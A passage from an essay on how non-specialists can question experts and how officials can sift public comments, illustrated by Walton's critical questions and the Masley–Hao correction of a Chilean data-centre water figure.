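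One anonymous comment under a Transformer article about AI safety advocacy contains both a useful correction and a dismissal. The commenter says that a labour report's "global" data leaves out the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and anyone with the report could check this. The commenter also says that unemployed people don't need more representation in AI safety, because job losses are a governance problem and not a safety problem. Data can't settle that claim, because it depends on how one defines "safety". Perhaps the two problems need separate names, but that wouldn't mean unemployed people have nothing useful to say.

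### Questions for an expert

The philosopher Douglas Walton worked on the opposite problem, how a non-specialist can question an expert without being one. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997), he treats an expert's word as a good reason to accept a claim for now, unless the answers to certain critical questions weaken it:

- How credible is this person as an expert?
- Does the claim fall within the person's field?
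- What exactly did the person say?
- Is the person trustworthy, or is there a reason to suspect bias?
- Do other experts agree?
- What evidence does the person have?

The teacher can ask all of these questions without knowing how a language model works. The engineer's word is good evidence of what the AI tutor now shows, but the company pays the engineer, so the board should spend five minutes trying the tutor itself. Whether weaker pupils learn less is a question about teaching, and an engineer who answered it confidently would be judging a matter outside their expertise, which is called epistemic trespassing.

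Walton also expected the person asking to support some of these questions. In a 2007 paper with Thomas Gordon and Henry Prakken, he distinguished them from questions that the expert's side should answer as soon as anyone raises them. If the teacher asks what evidence the engineer has, the engineer should provide some. But if she suggests that the engineer is untrustworthy, or that other experts disagree, she should give her grounds. Otherwise anyone could get an expert's opinion set aside just by asking whether the expert was honest.

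### The water figure in *Empire of AI*

In 2025 a blogger, Andy Masley, corrected a bestselling book about AI. In *Empire of AI*, the technology journalist Karen Hao had written that a data centre Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. Masley, who led an effective altruism organisation in Washington, thought this was impossible. He wasn't an expert on water or data centres, and called himself "just some guy" in a WIRED story that Undark (2025) republished.

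Hao's endnotes set out the calculation. Google had told the Chilean government that the centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, which comes to 5,329,584,000 litres a year. The book gave residents' use in 2019 as 5,097,946 litres. Dividing the centre's annual figure by the residents' gives 1,045.

In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, Masley (2025) divided the figure for residents' water use by the number of people and days. The result was less than 0.2 litres per person per day, but an adult needs to drink at least two. He suspected that the figure was in cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each. That would make it about 159 litres per person per day, a normal amount for a household supply. He also found a document from the local water system showing that its roughly 650,000 customers, including businesses, used about 230 litres each.

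In her exchange with Masley under the article, Hao explained that the number had seemed strange to her too. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the water agency whether it had confused the units but got no reply. Other journalists and organisations that had followed the story then corroborated the number, so she kept it. They may well have relied on the same document or on each other, in which case their agreement added very little evidence.

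Hao acknowledged the error in November. On 17 December she published the corrected sentence, which says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos" (Hao, 2025). The corrected ratio of the data centre's potential water use to the population's is 1.045. She explained that the agency had labelled cubic metres as litres. But she accepted that she could have avoided the mistake by checking whether the numbers made sense, and took full responsibility.

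She also corrected a second passage in the book, changing "consume" to "use" where it had said that AI could consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Masley had pointed out that the study behind this figure counted withdrawals, meaning all the water that data centres and power stations take from a source, including what they put back. The study estimated that about 9% of that water would be consumed, meaning that it would evaporate.

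Masley and Hao still disagree about whether to count the most water the data centre could take or the amount it would probably take. Masley notes that a Google site in Oregon with a similar limit used only about a fifth of its limit, and so puts the book's original error at a factor of about 4,500. Hao replies that nobody knows how much to reduce the figure for a centre that doesn't exist, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked to increase its limit at three Spanish data centres by 48%. Both have a point, so a careful writer would give the maximum, label it as a maximum, and add what similar sites have used.

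### Which conclusions changed

The correction refuted the claim that one building could use a thousand times as much water as a whole community, but not the residents' objection that the centre would take scarce drinking water during a drought. A local campaign group had independently found the correct figure of 169 litres a second in a 347-page filing. Google later halted the project after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer. One commenter under Masley's article argued that the corrected ratio was more worrying, because residents' use would barely affect a source that could supply a thousand times what they need, while a source close to its limit might run short.

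The correction also didn't prove Masley's broader view, stated in the title of another post, "The AI Water Issue Is Fake". In the story that Undark republished, experts told WIRED that the public often exaggerates the problem and that it isn't a national crisis in the United States. But they also said that new AI data centres could be a big problem in places already short of water. A thousandfold mistake about one town is weak evidence about other towns, and Jonathan Koomey, who has studied computing's use of energy and water, said that each project needs its own assessment.

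Masley's criticism was still a useful correction, because he quoted the sentence, showed his arithmetic and offered a replacement. It is less clear that he would have been as thorough with an ally, since he began writing about the subject to defend his own use of chatbots. He says in *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) that he doesn't simply pick the lowest number. He relies partly on estimates from an organisation more critical of AI than he is, which is a good sign, though we have this from Masley himself.

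Masley would have been easy to dismiss. He worked for a movement with close ties to AI safety, an industry group had approvingly shared one of his posts, and people at parties had called him a "tech bro" for asking about the numbers. None of this changed the fact that a person can't live on 0.2 litres of water a day, and neither did Hao's engineering degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or her four fact-checkers. Masley mentioned her degree more than once to show how surprising the mistake was. This made his criticism somewhat more heated without strengthening his argument.

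The comments contain a purer dismissal. One reader complained that Hao's first reply hadn't admitted the mistake. Another told him that he had "accomplished nothing of note" in his career and should publish something before lecturing authors. The second reader apologised for being harsh after a polite challenge, but said that whether the point was correct "isn't really material".

Masley has since become an authority himself. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* calls him the leading expert on the topic. He told Mounk, in *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, that AI models often bring up his name when people ask for "the AI water guy". His readers may therefore stop checking his figures. In his article on Hao's book, he converts 3.8 million litres a day into 1.767 billion litres a year, but the correct figure is 1.387 billion.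 His conclusion still stands, because either figure is about 3% of what the local water system sells.

### When to screen by credentials

Masley's article was one good comment on a popular book. An official running a public consultation may get a thousand comments, most not worth reading carefully, and can't investigate them all.

Suppose specialists send 100 comments, of which 40 are useful, and other people send 900, of which 45 are useful. An official who reads only the specialists' comments misses 45 of the 85 useful ones. But reading the other 900 is a lot of work, because only one in 20 is useful.

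A quick check could help. Somebody looks at each of the 900 for a specific claim that a person could verify, and sets aside the rest. Suppose this keeps 40 of the 45 useful comments and 100 of the others. With these invented numbers, the choices look like this:

| What the official reads | Careful readings | Useful comments found | Readings per useful comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
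| Everyone else | 900 | 45 | 20 |
| Everyone else, after a quick check | 140 | 40 | 3.5 |

Reading all the specialists' comments and only the non-specialists' comments that pass the quick check takes 240 careful readings and finds 80 of the 85 useful comments. If the check takes one minute and a careful reading takes 20, finding a useful comment from a non-specialist takes about 93 minutes, including the checks. It takes 50 minutes for a specialist's comment, and 400 for a non-specialist's without the check.

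Screening by credentials is reasonable when time is very short. An official with time to read only 100 comments carefully should choose those from specialists, which will include 40 useful ones, compared with about 29 among the checked comments. During a cyberattack, officials with only hours to decide may have no time to consult anyone but specialists. Screening by credentials is also reasonable when nobody can easily check what people say, so that their training is the best evidence available.

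It is much harder to justify in a consultation that lasts two months. Specialists also tend to notice the same things. If 30 of their 40 useful comments point out the same fault, the official has learned at most 11 things from them, and might do better to read a comment from a nurse or a teacher carefully next.

A quick check will miss people who know something but write badly, which is partly why five useful comments are lost in the example. It would also throw out every comment about values, since "I don't want a machine teaching my son" contains nothing to verify. Officials should sort those comments separately and count them as answers to a different question. They could also occasionally read a random sample of the rejected comments to see what the check is missing.

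### What each side can do

Non-specialists can make their comments much easier to use by separating what they know from what they infer and what they have taken from somebody else. The teacher might write:

- **Known:** "Last week I watched nine of my 28 pupils type nonsense until the answer appeared."
- **Inferred:** "I think weaker pupils will learn less, because they do this most."
- **Deferred:** "A colleague who teaches computing says the company can't switch this off. I haven't checked."

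If the colleague is wrong, the board can correct the mistake and still take the nine pupils seriously. If she had written the whole letter in the same confident tone, one mistake about software might have discredited the rest.

In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen advises people who repeat a claim to say where they got it, so that listeners don't count the same source twice and can discard the claim if the source proves unreliable. Hao's endnote gave the source, and without it Masley would have found the mistake much harder to explain. Benson-Tilsen adds that people who defer can say what would make them stop, such as learning that the expert has often been wrong. Instead of defending a technical claim they can't assess, they can name the person they trust and suggest that the challenger argue with that person.

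Benson-Tilsen also suggests arguing from a weaker claim that people can judge for themselves, if it is enough to support the conclusion. To ask for a trial before the rule takes effect, the teacher only needs to show that pupils in her class are copying answers, not that AI tutors harm learning in general.

Specialists should say what would change their minds, preferably before the evidence comes in. The engineer could promise to oppose the rule if weaker pupils' scores in a supervised test fell after a term. That gives the teacher something to measure and makes it harder for the engineer to explain away a bad result later. Some specialists do change their minds in public. Masley says that the researcher behind the popular claim that one chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water now thinks current models use about 30 times less.

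Specialists should also say how far they already agree with a correction, before they are certain. The reader who criticised Hao's first reply later said she should simply have admitted the mistake. If she had said instead that Masley was probably right but the units might still be litres, he would have been surprised, but would have reserved judgment until she followed it up. She had promised to send someone to the agency's offices, which was more diligent than most authors would be. But if she had also said which answer she now thought more likely, readers would have known whether to keep using the figure while they waited.

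### Critics who argue in bad faith

A specialist may object that requiring experts to give reasons helps people who don't care about the answer. Someone can invent a specific-sounding objection in a minute, and refuting it takes perhaps a day. Companies or campaigners who want to delay a rule could keep experts busy indefinitely by demanding reasons, and the most conscientious experts would lose the most time.

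A reader who mocked another reader's career later said that a language model had written half of the comment and that it was largely trolling. The target had already written a careful answer of several hundred words. In July 2009, climate scientists at the University of East Anglia received about 60 freedom-of-information requests in roughly a week, many of them copied from a template on a blog, and understandably saw this as harassment. An independent review in 2010 found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty, but it also found that they had consistently failed to be open enough, so their critics had a fair complaint despite behaving badly.

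The four questions offer specialists some protection, because they require something of critics too. Specialists needn't yet reply in detail to someone who names no specific claim and gives no reason. Walton's rule about supporting an accusation also means they don't have to answer every suggestion that they are biased. If someone raises a specific objection, a specialist can answer it once in public and refer later critics to that answer, so sixty copies of one request need only one reply. A critic who repeats the objection should have to say what is wrong with the answer.

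None of this requires judging a critic's motives, which is an advantage because specialists often mistake angry people for dishonest ones, and a dishonest critic may still have found a real error. Specialists can limit how long they spend on each objection, provided they apply the same limit to objections from friends.

A determined campaign could still defeat the system. Suppose it sent the official in the screening example another 2,000 comments, all different and specific enough to pass the quick check. The official would then have to read more than 50 comments carefully for each useful one, up from 3.5, and would be right to go back to reading specialists first and only a random sample of the rest.
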